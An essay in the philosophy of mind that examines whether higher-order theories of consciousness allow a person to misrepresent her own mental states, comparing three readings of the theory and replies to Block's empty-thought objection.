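# Can Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness Allow Misrepresentation of One's Own Mental States?

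## What higher-order theories claim, and three ways to read them

Higher-order theories of consciousness concern what separates conscious mental states from unconscious ones. On these theories, a perception, a pain or a desire is conscious when the person who has it is aware of having it. Most of their defenders trace that awareness to a further mental state that represents the original one. Philosophers call a state about the world or the body, such as seeing red, a first-order state, and a state about one's own mental states a higher-order state. Representations such as maps and memories can be inaccurate, and it is not obvious why a person's representations of her own mind should be any different. A higher-order theorist therefore has to decide what a person experiences when her higher-order state misdescribes its first-order target or has no target at all.

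According to David Rosenthal's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2026), most writers before the late nineteenth century took every mental state to be conscious, which left nothing to explain beyond what makes a state mental. John Locke wrote in 1689 that consciousness is the perception of what passes in one's own mind, but he too thought that all mental states are conscious. Leibniz allowed unconscious perceptions and posited a separate factor, apperception, to explain why some perceptions are conscious. Modern higher-order theories date from the work of David Armstrong in 1968, Rosenthal in 1986 and Peter Carruthers in 1996, who each arrived at a version independently.

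Blindsight is a standard example of what higher-order theories set out to explain. Some people who lose part of the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain that handles an early stage of visual processing, report seeing nothing in one region of the visual field. When experimenters ask them to guess what is there, they guess remarkably well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, they can tell a horizontal grating from a vertical one, grasp objects in the blind region with roughly 80 percent or more of normal accuracy, and catch a ball thrown from that side. Their visual systems evidently take in the grating and the ball, but they report no awareness of seeing them.

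Higher-order theorists hold that this missing awareness is what distinguishes conscious from unconscious seeing, but blindsight alone does not establish that. Fred Dretske argued that the patients' visual states are too coarse to count as perceptions and resemble unconscious beliefs. Robert Kirk proposed that conscious perceptions are available to thought, while unconscious ones merely guide movement, and a perception can be available to thought without the person being aware of it. A few philosophers accept that blindsight patients have experiences they are unaware of. The case for the higher-order approach therefore depends less on blindsight than on a general principle about what "conscious" means.

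### The transitivity principle

If someone were in pain but in no way aware of being in pain, few people would call the pain conscious. Rosenthal calls the general claim the transitivity principle: a mental state is conscious only if one is suitably aware of being in it. The name comes from grammar, since "conscious" is used transitively when a person is conscious of a noise and intransitively when a pain is conscious. The principle characterises the intransitive kind of consciousness in terms of the transitive kind. This is not circular, because a person can be conscious of something through a state that is not itself conscious. In subliminal priming, for instance, a person's mind represents a stimulus that she never consciously sees.

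In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, the philosopher Josh Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) treat the principle as common sense rather than as part of a theory. They think it determines what any theory of consciousness has to explain. Critics reply that what most needs explaining is instead what an experience is like for the person who has it, a phrase that goes back to Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper on bats. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer by pointing to Nagel's own emphasis on the word "for" and asking how a state could be like anything for a person who was wholly unaware of it.

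Daniel Stoljar reads Nagel differently. On his analysis, a state is conscious if part of its nature is that the person in it feels some way, whether or not they are aware of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that unconscious anxiety can alter someone's mood precisely because it is anxiety, so Stoljar's analysis would wrongly count it as conscious. Stoljar can weaken this objection by distinguishing a state that consists partly in feeling some way from one that merely causes a feeling. But most parties to the debate accept some version of the transitivity principle, and the argument over misrepresentation takes place largely among them.

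Two refinements matter for that argument. First, the awareness must seem direct. If a trusted friend tells a man that he is jealous, and he believes it, he is aware of his jealousy, but the jealousy may be no more conscious than before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives a similar example, a desire to kill one's boss that one infers from a session with a psychiatrist. Second, Rosenthal holds that the awareness only has to seem direct, even if it actually rests on inference. A man might unconsciously notice the spring in his own step, unconsciously infer that he is cheerful, and then simply think that he is. On Rosenthal's view, his cheerfulness is conscious because he is unaware of any inference behind the thought. Other higher-order theorists need not accept this.

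The person must also be aware of herself as being in the state. If one person could sense another's headache directly, that would not make the headache conscious. In Weisberg and Rosenthal's version, which includes both refinements, a state is conscious when its owner is appropriately aware of herself as being in it.

The word "appropriately" is important to the principle. *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False*, which reads the principle as an "if and only if" claim, argues from studies of metacognition (people's monitoring of their own mental processes) that someone can be aware of a state without the state thereby becoming conscious. Rosenthal denies that metacognition is the relevant kind of awareness, arguing that people can unconsciously monitor states of which they are wholly unaware. This defence is fair but incomplete, because the theorist must still explain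 what the relevant kind of awareness is.

### Thoughts and inner perceptions

Rosenthal holds that the awareness consists in a thought. When a woman consciously sees red, she is in a first-order state of seeing red and also has a higher-order thought, such as "I am seeing red". This thought actually occurs, and it is an assertion about her. Carruthers for a time defended a variant that requires only a disposition to have such a thought, but he has since abandoned higher-order theories.

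The higher-order thought is usually not itself conscious. If it had to be, the transitivity principle would require a further thought about it, then another about that one, and so on without end. Higher-order theorists avoid this regress by holding that an unconscious thought about the seeing is enough to make the seeing conscious. The higher-order thought becomes conscious only when the woman introspects, turning her attention from the red thing to her own seeing of it, because she then has a third-order thought about the higher-order one. So nobody can confirm the theory by looking inward and finding the thoughts. They are theoretical posits, and the case for them depends on what they explain. They may explain why awareness of one's own experience seems so immediate, since a person who does not notice the thought will not notice anything between the experience and their awareness of it.

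The rival account, which Armstrong and later William Lycan defended, models the awareness on perception, with an inner faculty that scans a person's mental states much as her eyes scan a room. Lycan argued that people can experience far more shades and tones than they have concepts for, so thoughts, which are built out of concepts, are too coarse to represent them all. Rosenthal and his allies reply that comparative concepts such as "darker than" can capture many of these differences. They add that inner perception has no sense organ and no sensory qualities of its own, whereas sight has colours and hearing has pitches. Lycan has since given up the view, and now thinks that attention to a first-order state is enough to make a person aware of it, without any higher-order representation.

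An old objection to inner perception is that an inner sense could malfunction, so that a perception of red might lead it to register that things seem orange. Scott Sturgeon pressed this against the perceptual account. Such an error would conflict with a strong intuition that to think one is having a certain experience simply is to be having it. The objection applies just as well to higher-order thoughts, because thoughts can also be false.

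### Three scenarios and three readings

Weisberg and Rosenthal compare three scenarios in which a woman has the higher-order thought "I, myself, am seeing red", and it seems to her to come from no inference. In the accurate scenario, she is seeing red. In the inaccurate scenario, she is seeing green, so there is a mismatch: the thought has an existing target but misdescribes it. In the empty scenario, she is in no visual state, and the thought is an empty higher-order thought. Both the inaccurate and empty scenarios are cases of false consciousness, in the non-political sense of being aware of oneself as in a mental state one is not in.

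What it is like for her in each case depends on how one understands the phrase "aware of oneself as being in a state". Ordinary uses of "aware" suggest different requirements. Jacob Berger observes in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States* that nobody can be aware of an apple that does not exist, but a person can be aware of a red apple as being green. The theory therefore has three readings, since a theorist could require that the state exist and be as the thought describes it, only that it exist, or neither.

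On the fully relational reading, a state is conscious if and only if it exists, its owner has a suitable higher-order thought about it, and that thought represents it accurately. On the existence-only reading, the state must exist and be the target of a suitable higher-order thought, but the thought may misrepresent it. On the non-relational reading, the content of the higher-order thought alone determines what experience is like, whether or not the thought has a target.

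| | She is seeing red | She is seeing green | She is seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully relational | Conscious, and like seeing red | No conscious experience of colour | No conscious visual state |
| Existence-only | Conscious, and like seeing red | Her perception of green is conscious, although the thought misdescribes it | No conscious visual state |
| Non-relational | Like seeing red | Like seeing red | Like seeing red |

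The philosopher Rocco Gennaro comes close to the fully relational reading. He requires a conceptual match between the higher-order thought and its target, and concludes that if one is about red and the other about green, neither a reddish nor a greenish experience results. The match may be partial. A person with associative agnosia, who can see a whistle but not recognise it, may have a higher-order thought about something silver and roundish, and on Gennaro's view she consciously experiences the whistle as silver and roundish. According to Berger, who criticises the position, Jonah Wilberg applies the requirement feature by feature. If someone thinks she perceives a red apple while perceiving a green one, she consciously perceives an apple, but her perception of its colour is not conscious. If she has the thought but perceives nothing, she only seems to be in a conscious state.

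Neither has to deny that false higher-order thoughts occur. Rosenthal points out that a theorist who dislikes misrepresentation could stipulate that it never happens, though he sees no good reason to do so. The fully relational reading instead allows for false higher-order thoughts but denies that they make anything conscious.

The existence-only reading comes from taking a common formulation literally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a conscious state is one that causes, without inference, a higher-order thought about that state. The state must exist, since only an existing state can cause anything, but the thought need not be accurate. The formulation also leaves open whether the woman who is seeing green has an experience like seeing green or like seeing red.

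Weisberg and Rosenthal take the non-relational view of what experience is like. They think all three scenarios are alike for the woman, because what it is like for her is a matter of how she is aware of her states. Berger agrees, and so does Richard Brown in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*, where he describes the widespread relational reading of Rosenthal as a mistake. They disagree about what is conscious in the empty scenario. Weisberg and Rosenthal say it is the state she represents herself as being in, even though that state does not exist. Ned Block thinks this position is contradictory. Berger instead says that the woman is conscious and that consciousness was never a property of states. Brown locates the experience in the higher-order state itself. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, also lists models on which the higher-order and first-order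 contents belong to the same state, including Uriah Kriegel's self-representational theory.

### From accuracy to incorrigibility

The fully relational reading has a consequence for self-knowledge that takes only a few steps to derive.

1. Suppose that a woman has a conscious state, C.
2. On the fully relational reading, she then has a higher-order thought about C, and C is as that thought describes it.
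3. Suppose also that she is wrong about C, in the sense that this thought misdescribes it.
4. C then both is and is not as the thought describes it, which is impossible.
5. So if a state is conscious, the higher-order thought about it is true.

A neuroscientist might have excellent evidence that the woman's visual system is responding to green while she reports seeing red. On this reading, the evidence shows at most that the perception she is mistaken about was not conscious with respect to its colour. Any proof of error would also prove that the case falls outside the guarantee. She is therefore incorrigible about her conscious states, meaning that no evidence could show her to be wrong about one.

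A person is infallible about something if she cannot be wrong about it, and incorrigible if nobody could show that she is wrong. Someone's memory of a dream, for example, might be wrong even though no trace of the dream survives to correct it. Weisberg and Rosenthal describe ordinary inner awareness in similar terms. A person can check what she sees by touch, but she has no second inner sense to check the first, so error about her own mind seems impossible when it is only hard to detect. They think there can still be theoretical reasons to conclude that it has occurred. The derivation above instead uses the definition of a conscious state to conclude that error about conscious states is impossible. Incorrigibility follows, because nobody can show that a person is wrong if she cannot be wrong.

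The guarantee covers only the higher-order thoughts that make states conscious, so a woman who accepts a bad theory about whether or why she is anxious can still be wrong. It also gives her no way to tell which of her states are conscious. In the empty scenario she would sincerely report that she was consciously seeing red, and on the fully relational reading the report would be false. On that reading, if a state is conscious, the thought that makes it conscious is true, but having such a thought does not guarantee that she is in the state. The reading therefore does not support the intuition behind Sturgeon's objection, that thinking one has an experience guarantees having it.

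The same argument supports a weaker conclusion on the existence-only reading, where a person can misdescribe a conscious state but cannot be wrong that there is some state to describe. On the non-relational reading, she can be wrong even about that, but not about what her experience is like, because the higher-order thought determines what it is like. Evidence about her visual system could then correct her belief that she was seeing red, but not her belief that her experience was like seeing red.

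## Seeing green while thinking that one sees red

Suppose the woman in the mismatch scenario, who is seeing green but thinks she is seeing red, is looking at a leaf. The three readings of the higher-order theory differ on how the leaf looks to her.

Karen Neander (1998) and Joseph Levine (2001) used such cases against higher-order theories. In *Some Like It HOT* (1997), Byrne had argued similarly from the more extreme case of a thought with no target. He said that if the thought alone settles what the experience is like, the first-order state explains nothing, and the theorist still has to explain how a single thought could produce an experience.

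Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, sees no good reason to stipulate that mismatches never happen. Sensations of red, green and blue can all be conscious, but they differ in colour quality. Being conscious is therefore a different property from having a certain quality, and he sees no obvious reason why a person's awareness of a sensation could not be wrong about its quality. An opponent might reply that being conscious is related to the various qualities as being coloured is related to being red or green. Rosenthal answers that thoughts can be conscious although they arguably have no sensory quality, and that being coloured is a different property from being red anyway. But different properties can be inseparable, since nothing can be red without being coloured. His argument therefore does not prove that mismatches are possible, though it does put the burden of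 proof on anyone who thinks they are not.

### Red, green or nothing

Levine posed a dilemma. If the woman's experience is like seeing red, her perception of green seems to contribute nothing to what it is like, and if it is like seeing green, her higher-order thought seems to contribute nothing. The fully relational reading adds a third possibility, that she has no conscious experience of the leaf's colour.

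Rosenthal gives the non-relational answer, that her experience is like seeing red. One problem with this answer is that her perception should still lead her to judge that the leaf is green, while her higher-order thought should lead her to say that it looks red. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes, about Sturgeon's red and orange example, that such conflicts never seem to occur. Rosenthal does not have to predict that they are common, because his theory allows mismatches without implying that there are any. But if a mismatch did occur, he would have to accept that someone could sincerely report both things about the same leaf.

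Allowing such mistakes also raises a problem about what causes people's behaviour. Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, imagines someone who takes a tickle for a headache. If it feels to him just like a headache, he will probably take an aspirin, and the tickle cannot explain why. Rosenthal attributes such effects to the higher-order thought. Raymont objects that a thought that makes someone feel and act as if he had a headache seems to be a headache, in which case he has made no mistake. The objection is not decisive. A man who wrongly believes that his house is on fire will run outside, but his belief is not a fire. But the comparison helps Rosenthal only if there is more to a headache than how it feels and what it leads people to do.

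On the view that the woman's experience is like seeing green, the higher-order thought makes her perception conscious, but its content doesn't affect what the experience is like. This is one way to develop the existence-only reading. She would then be aware of herself only as seeing red, so she would be unaware of the quality of her own experience. The transitivity principle is attractive largely because it seems to exclude that. As Raymont reports, Neander argued that the principle loses its point if a person can count as conscious of a state while being completely wrong about its nature. The man with the tickle is not aware of anything ticklish, so it is hard to see how his tickle could be conscious.

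Neander's argument supports the view that the woman has no conscious experience of colour. The fully relational reading escapes Levine's dilemma because it makes both states necessary for conscious experience. However, the woman would not notice that anything was missing, because she would have the same higher-order thought as someone who really was seeing red. She would say just as confidently that the leaf looked red, whereas blindsight patients deny having the experience they lack. A defender also has to explain why the same thought goes with an experience in one person and with none in the other. Saying that a conscious state requires a match by definition settles which cases to call conscious, but it does not explain what happens to her.

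### The division of phenomenal labour

Higher-order theories seem to divide the work of producing an experience between two states, hence the title of Neander's paper, "The division of phenomenal labour" ("phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like). The first-order state supplies a quality, such as redness, and the higher-order thought supplies awareness of it. But if the woman's experience of the leaf is like seeing red, the higher-order thought supplies both. Neander concluded that a theorist who accepts this has changed the subject, because the theory had to explain the qualities of sensations. Levine similarly wrote that the first-order state apparently "plays no genuine role in determining the qualitative character of experience".

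Sam Coleman, whose argument Rosenthal discusses, extends this point from cases of error to cases where the higher-order thought is accurate. If the woman were seeing red, and her perception disappeared while her higher-order thought remained, her experience would stay the same. Coleman infers that the perception contributed nothing to her experience even while it was there.

That inference is too quick. A portrait would look the same if the sitter had since died, but the sitter still affected how it looks. In the same way, the woman's perception may shape her experience by causing her to have one higher-order thought rather than another. Rosenthal accepts that perception has this causal role, but no other. So the disagreement is over whether a perception must be part of an experience or need only help cause it.

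Rosenthal adds that perceptions have many other effects. An unconscious perception can prime a person, affecting how she responds to later stimuli. It probably also contributes to the Stroop effect, in which people find it harder to process a colour word when the letters are in a different colour. This suggests a way to detect a mismatch, since the woman's reaction times might be those of someone seeing green even while she reported seeing red. But these effects do not answer Neander's complaint that the perception contributes nothing to what the experience is like.

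Rosenthal's more direct reply is that his critics' only reason to think the same properties govern a person's responses and her experience is that it seems so from the inside. If perceptions are not conscious by themselves, introspection cannot reveal what they contribute. That is a good reply to critics who rely on introspection, but Neander's worry need not depend on it. Higher-order theorists promised to explain how a perception becomes conscious. If the perception's quality never enters into the experience, they have arguably explained only how someone comes to seem to herself to have a conscious perception.

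### Learning to taste wine

It is also unclear how having a higher-order thought could make a person's experience like seeing red or like tasting wine, since such thoughts have no sensory qualities. In a 2008 article, Weisberg and Rosenthal answer with an argument about wine tasting. A beginner may be unable to tell two wines apart by taste, but after learning suitable terms for describing wine, she sometimes comes to experience the tastes as different. She has learned concepts along with the words, and these let her draw finer distinctions in her thoughts about the qualities of her own sensations. Weisberg and Rosenthal conclude that if such thoughts can make her experience more detailed, they can presumably also explain why there is an experience at all.

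The Stanford Encyclopedia entry extends the argument to music, where a course in appreciation might help someone hear oboes and clarinets as different for the first time. It also contains the main objection, that the new concepts do not seem to be about experiences. "Oaky" and "tanniny" describe wine, and "oboe" describes a type of sound, so these are first-order concepts, and learning them may change the perception itself. Similarly, when a person recognises the rabbit in a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, the same lines suddenly have a front and a back, and this change does not seem to require new thoughts about her own mind.

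Weisberg and Rosenthal could reply that a trained taster applies "oaky" to her sensation as well as to the wine. That may be true, but the example does not show which use of the concept changes her experience. One could test this by checking whether training also improves tasters' unconscious discriminations, for example in priming. If it does, training has probably changed the first-order state. If only their reports become more refined, the higher-order explanation looks better.

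Even if Weisberg and Rosenthal are right about the tasters, the final step of their argument is weak. Concepts may sharpen our experience of a sensory quality, but it does not follow that a thought could produce such an experience without the quality. Raymont points out that, on Rosenthal's own account of learning, new concepts do not create sensory qualities but enable people to distinguish more finely among the qualities their sensations already have. Raymont uses this against the idea of a sensory state that does not exist, but it also matters for the woman looking at the leaf, because her perception has no red quality for her concept of red to pick out. Rosenthal can say that the thought only makes it seem to her that she is in a state with a red quality, but then the wine example, where the qualities are already there, is not much of a guide to her case.

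### Leaving out a shade and getting it wrong

The wine example also shows that a higher-order thought can be incomplete or false. It is incomplete if a woman is seeing crimson and thinks only that she is seeing red, and false if she is seeing green and thinks that she is seeing red.

Rosenthal counts both as misrepresentation. He argues that misrepresentation happens whenever someone glances at a crowd and sees red and blue shirts. The person's visual states are surely of specific shades, but the experience is usually just of generic red and blue. He concludes that what it is like for the person does not accurately represent the visual states.

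Ned Block, a critic of higher-order theories, asked in 2011 why anyone should think there can be an experience of red that is not an experience of any shade of red. Rosenthal replies that "experience" is ambiguous here. Block is probably right that every visual state of red is of a particular shade, but what it is like for the person can still be generic. Block could deny that the visual state and what it is like for the person are distinct. That is the point in dispute, so neither of them can settle it by describing the crowd.

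Even if Rosenthal is right about the shirts, the example does little to undermine the fully relational reading. Crimson is a shade of red, so the thought "I am seeing red" is true of someone who is seeing crimson. It would be false only if it represented her visual state as having no particular shade, and there is no reason to think it does. A defender of the reading can say that the perception is conscious as a perception of red but not as a perception of crimson. This commits the defender to generic experiences, which Rosenthal also accepts, but not to any error about a conscious state. Only cases like that of the green leaf challenge the requirement of accuracy.

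### How close a match has to be

A coarse thought such as "I am seeing a colour" would be true of the woman whether she was seeing red or green. More specific thoughts are more likely to be wrong, and people often seem to be aware of quite specific shades. The fully relational reading therefore needs a standard for how accurate a specific thought must be.

Imagine a row of 201 colour patches, numbered 0 to 200, that runs from pure red through orange and yellow to green. No one can see the difference between neighbouring patches. A woman looks at each patch in turn, and her visual state tracks its colour exactly, but her higher-order thought is always that she is seeing the red of patch 0. The patch number then measures the size of the mismatch between her visual state and her thought.

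If the match has to be exact, her perception of colour is conscious only at patch 0, and not at patch 1, although she could not tell the two patches apart. In real life the requirement would be even harsher, because perceptual systems are noisy. If her visual states varied by a step or two while she looked steadily at patch 0, her experience of its colour would keep disappearing and coming back without her noticing. A sensible defender will allow some tolerance, say 30 steps. Then the woman has a conscious experience of colour at patch 30 and none at patch 31, although her thought is the same and the change in her visual state is too small for anyone to detect.

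Any fixed tolerance above zero also brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. At patch 30, the woman sees a slightly orange red and thinks that she is seeing pure red. If her experience is like seeing pure red, her thought determines the exact shade, and her perception only has to be close enough. If her experience is like seeing the orange red, she is wrong about a conscious experience, and a scientist who could measure her visual state could show this. Either way, she has a conscious state that her thought misdescribes. The argument for incorrigibility in the previous section depends on this being impossible. With a tolerance, it shows only that she cannot be wrong by more than 30 steps.

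A defender could try to remove the sharp edge by saying that consciousness comes in degrees. For example, the degree might fall steadily from 1 at patch 0 to 0 at patch 60, so that a mismatch of d steps gives a degree of 1 − d/60, or 0 if d is more than 60.

| Patch | Exact match | Tolerance of 30 steps | Degree of consciousness, 1 − d/60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Conscious | Conscious | 1 |
| 15 | Not conscious | Conscious | 0.75 |
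| 30 | Not conscious | Conscious | 0.50 |
| 31 | Not conscious | Not conscious | 0.48 |
| 60 | Not conscious | Not conscious | 0 |
| 200 | Not conscious | Not conscious | 0 |

Each step now makes a difference of only one sixtieth. But it is not clear what a degree of 0.5 means. If it means that her experience is half as vivid, she ought to be aware of the fading. She is not, because her thought is the same at every patch, so she would be wrong about how vivid her experience was. If her thought did change with the fading, it would have to track a mismatch without correcting it.

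Another option is to say that the edge is vague. Few people think there is a precise point in the row at which red ends and orange begins. If the woman's thought is simply that she is seeing red, it will be clearly true of the first patches, clearly false of the later ones, and borderline for some in between. The defender would not have to choose an arbitrary number, but would have to say that for some patches there is no definite answer to whether the woman is having a conscious experience of colour. That is harder to accept than the vagueness of "red", because people can leave it unsettled how far a word applies, but it is hard to imagine an experience that neither clearly exists nor clearly fails to exist.

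The most promising option builds on Jonah Wilberg's idea that a perception is conscious only in those respects in which the thought is right about it. Someone who sees the red of patch 0 also sees red, a warm colour and a colour. As the mismatch grows, the woman's thought stops being right about the shade, then about its being red, then about its being warm. Her experience becomes less specific in stages, and at patch 200 she still has an experience of colour. Incorrigibility survives, because whatever she is right about stays conscious and she is wrong only about what is not conscious. But each stage still ends at a sharp boundary, though less is lost there than if the whole experience vanished at once. The defender also has to accept an experience of colour that is of no colour in particular. Rosenthal reports that Block denied such an experience was possible, and Block's doubt is more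 persuasive here than it was about generic red.

A defender might instead deny that the woman's thought would stay the same. Weisberg and Rosenthal mention that a severe mismatch might prevent the higher-order thought from forming. Someone might then experience green as turquoise but never as red. If the thought usually followed the perception along the row, the woman would think that she was seeing orange by the time she reached the orange patches, and her experience would change colour gradually. People's minds may well work this way, which would explain why nobody reports colours vanishing. But this is a claim about what causes higher-order thoughts, so supporters of any of the three readings can make it. As Weisberg and Rosenthal say, one can still ask what the experience would be like if a mismatch occurred, even if the laws of nature rule it out.

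## A higher-order thought about a state that does not exist

At the far end of the row of patches, the woman's thought that she is seeing red badly misrepresents her perception, but the perception exists. In the empty scenario, she has the same thought but is in no visual state at all. In *The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct* (2011), Block argued that such an empty higher-order thought leads the theory into a contradiction. This charge is more serious than Byrne and Neander's complaint that the theory explains too little, because an inconsistent theory cannot be true.

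Block aimed the argument at what he calls ambitious higher-order theories, such as Rosenthal's, which try to explain what experiences are like. A modest theory tries only to explain how people are aware of some of their mental states, so it can allow that other states have an experiential character even though nobody is aware of them. According to the blog post *Phenomenally HOT*, Block himself thinks there are such states.

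### Block's argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. What an experience is like depends only on the higher-order thought. So the woman with the empty thought has an experience just like that of someone who is seeing red.
2. Anyone who has an experience is in a conscious state.
3. A state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, through a suitable higher-order thought.
4. The state that the woman's thought is about does not exist, so it cannot be a conscious state that she is in.
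5. She has no further thought about her higher-order thought, so she is not aware of being in that state either.
6. She has no other higher-order thoughts, so none of her other states is conscious.
7. It follows from 3 to 6 that she is in no conscious state, and from 1 and 2 that she is in one.

Even if minds never produce empty thoughts, as a theorist might reply, we can still ask what the theory would imply if they did, just as we can with mismatches. Whether brains do produce them is a separate question, and the main evidence comes from blind people who report seeing.

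Premises 5 and 6 just describe the case, so a higher-order theorist has to reject one of the other four, each of which someone has rejected.

| Who replies | Premise denied | What is conscious in the empty case |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 3, that the person must be aware of the state | Her higher-order state |
| Weisberg and Rosenthal | 4, that the state must exist | Her seeing red, which exists only as the object of her thought |
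| Berger | 2, that an experience requires a conscious state | The woman herself |
| Wilberg | 1, that she has an experience | Nothing |

### Macbeth's dagger

Weisberg and Rosenthal borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Macbeth seems to see a dagger, and in a sense he is aware of one although there isn't one. Philosophers call what a thought is about its intentional object, whether or not that object exists. The woman's seeing red is the intentional object of her thought, and she is aware of it in the same sense that Macbeth is aware of the dagger. Weisberg and Rosenthal think the transitivity principle requires only this kind of awareness, and conclude that a person can be in a conscious state that does not exist.

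Rosenthal defends the seemingly absurd claim that someone can be in a conscious state when there is no state that is conscious. He argues, in a passage Berger quotes, that the phrase "is in a conscious state" is nonextensional, meaning that it can be true of someone even if there is no such state. Similarly, a woman can be hunting a yeti although there are no yetis. If Rosenthal is right about the grammar, Block has not derived a contradiction.

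However, "is in a state" does not normally work like "is hunting". Nobody is in a panic unless there is a panic that they are in. Rosenthal has to say that the word "conscious" changes this, so that someone could be in a conscious panic without being in a panic. That may be consistent, but it is not how people ordinarily talk.

Another problem concerns which properties a nonexistent state can have. Someone who believes that Santa Claus is jolly represents him as jolly, and Rosenthal has suggested that a perception that exists only in thought can be conscious in much the same way. Mandik (2009), in *Beware of the Unicorn*, gives a reason to doubt this. In Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes takes drugs, but he is not someone Conan Doyle wrote about. Similarly, the woman's thought represents her as seeing red, but not as having a higher-order thought about seeing red. On Rosenthal's theory,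 being conscious consists in being the object of such a thought, so her seeing red is not conscious even in the situation her thought represents.

### Persons instead of states

The woman's thought is not entirely empty, as Weisberg and Rosenthal also point out, because it is the thought that she herself is seeing red, and she exists. Berger's reply centres on this point. The woman is like someone who takes a red apple to be green, because she is aware of a real thing, herself, but as being in a state that she is not in. Berger identifies consciousness with this awareness of oneself as being in some state. Since that awareness is a property of people, he concludes that an experience does not require a conscious state.

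A critic might doubt, as Hume did, that there is any self to be aware of. Berger answers that it may be enough for the theory if the woman is disposed to take the "I" in her thought to refer to whoever is thinking it.

Berger argues that thinking about an apple does nothing to the apple, so it would be odd if thinking about a perception did something special to the perception. Rosenthal, too, has written that higher-order thoughts "don't induce any changes whatever" in their targets. But a thing can acquire a property without changing in itself, as a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby. A perception might become conscious in a similar way when its owner has a thought about it. Berger accepts that the perception then acquires a relational property, but denies that consciousness requires it, because he thinks the higher-order thought is enough by itself. His reply therefore depends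 on the thought being sufficient, which the fully relational reading denies.

If the thought is sufficient, Berger avoids the contradiction. Block could still ask which of the woman's states gives her the experience, and Berger would have to say the higher-order thought. It is then hard to see why that thought should not count as the conscious state. Berger might regard this as a question about words. He says something similar about whether to call the person or the nonexistent state conscious, since he cannot see what evidence would decide it.

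### Making the higher-order state the conscious one

Brown accepts the conclusion that Berger avoids. In his 2015 paper and his 2025 book, he argues that the higher-order state itself is conscious in Nagel's sense, meaning that there is something it is like to be in it. The content of this state also distinguishes an experience of blue from an experience of the sound of a trumpet, according to a passage of the 2015 paper quoted in Closer To Truth's *Brown's HOROR Higher-Order Representationalism*. On this view, the empty case is not a problem, because the woman's higher-order state exists and being in it is like seeing red. But the view requires giving up the third premise, because she is not aware of being in that state.

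Weisberg and Rosenthal repeat their objection that a state cannot be like anything for someone wholly unaware of it. They also object that on Brown's view there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. Yet pains, they point out, are among the clearest examples of conscious states. They find it hard to count Brown's view as a higher-order theory, because no higher-order mechanism explains why the higher-order state is conscious, but they allow that the disagreement may be terminological.

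Gottlieb (2020), in *On ambitious higher-order theories of consciousness*, answers the complaint about pain by distinguishing two meanings of "conscious state". It can mean a state that has the property of being conscious, or a state in virtue of which there is something it is like for the person. He agrees with Berger that only people have that property, and with Brown that the higher-order state is the one in virtue of which there is something it is like. Since people are usually aware only of the first-order states that their higher-order states describe, they naturally call their pains conscious. The theory predicts this habit, so the habit is not evidence against it.

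Gottlieb also suggests that the higher-order state need not be a thought. Thinking about the Eiffel Tower is nothing like seeing it, and a state more like a perception might better explain the richness of experience. This would help with the old question of how a thought could produce an experience of red, but it would mean giving up Rosenthal's view that the higher-order state is a thought.

The loss of the transitivity principle is harder to make up for. Before Brown's paper appeared, Mandik pointed out that the principle was the main reason to believe the higher-order theory, and that conscious higher-order thoughts that nobody is aware of do not satisfy it. He thought the remaining theory was closer to Dretske's view that conscious states are those we are conscious with, not those we are conscious of.

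Mandik himself is willing to do without the principle. Every conscious state we are aware of is trivially one we are aware of, but the same is true of trees, and nobody infers that a tree cannot exist unless someone is aware of it. Introspection would not reveal any conscious states that their owners were unaware of, so the principle would seem true even if it were false. This explains away some of its appeal, but it does not answer the more direct intuition that a pain someone is wholly unaware of is not a conscious pain.

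### Farrell and Gottlieb on changing the subject

Block thought that allowing an experience in the empty case was "abusing" the notion of what it is like. Weisberg (2011) accepted the charge but argued that his use of the notion is the one that matters for a theory of consciousness. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* (2017), Farrell argues that Weisberg concedes too much by accepting it.

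Farrell starts from ordinary uses of the phrase "there is something it is like". He tries to avoid migraines partly because there is something it is like for him to have one, and this is true even when he is not having one. Similarly, there is some time it takes Rihanna to run a mile, even when she is sitting down. The sentence about migraines means that when he has a migraine, he has a certain feeling. Higher-order theorists cannot accept this, because they think that someone can have an unconscious migraine that feels like nothing. They also have to reject the natural assumption that only people who are having a migraine have this feeling. Farrell concludes that when these theorists say "there is something it is like for me to have a migraine", they mean "I represent myself as having a migraine".

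Nagel cannot have meant this. He introduced the phrase for something he thought physicalist theories, including Armstrong's higher-order theory, could not explain. Farrell therefore thinks higher-order theorists have answered an argument Block did not make. If they explain what experiences are like only in their own sense of the phrase, they explain only awareness of one's own states, and their ambitious theory is a modest one. Weisberg appeals to Nagel's word "for", but Farrell answers that dictionaries list no meaning of the word that implies awareness of one's own states.

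Farrell is probably right about what the phrase means, but a theory can tell us something surprising about a phenomenon without changing the subject. Before modern chemistry, people did not mean H2O by "water", yet the chemists who said that water is H2O were still talking about water. A higher-order theorist can likewise say that what it is like to have a migraine turns out to consist in how one represents oneself, and that the feeling can therefore occur without the migraine. Farrell's argument does rule out deriving this result from the meaning of the phrase, so the theorist has to show that the rest of the theory is good enough to justify it.

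Gottlieb thinks that higher-order theorists can keep the ordinary meaning. He holds that the experience belongs to the higher-order state, not the first-order state, even in the accurate scenario. The woman is in that higher-order state even when her thought is empty, so she is not having an experience that goes with a state she is not in. He adds that Nagel's sentence was about when an organism has conscious states, whereas Farrell's definition is about when an individual state is conscious. Two critics of higher-order theories, Byrne and Jeff Speaks, do not treat consciousness as a property of states either, so that position is hardly just a way to protect the theory.

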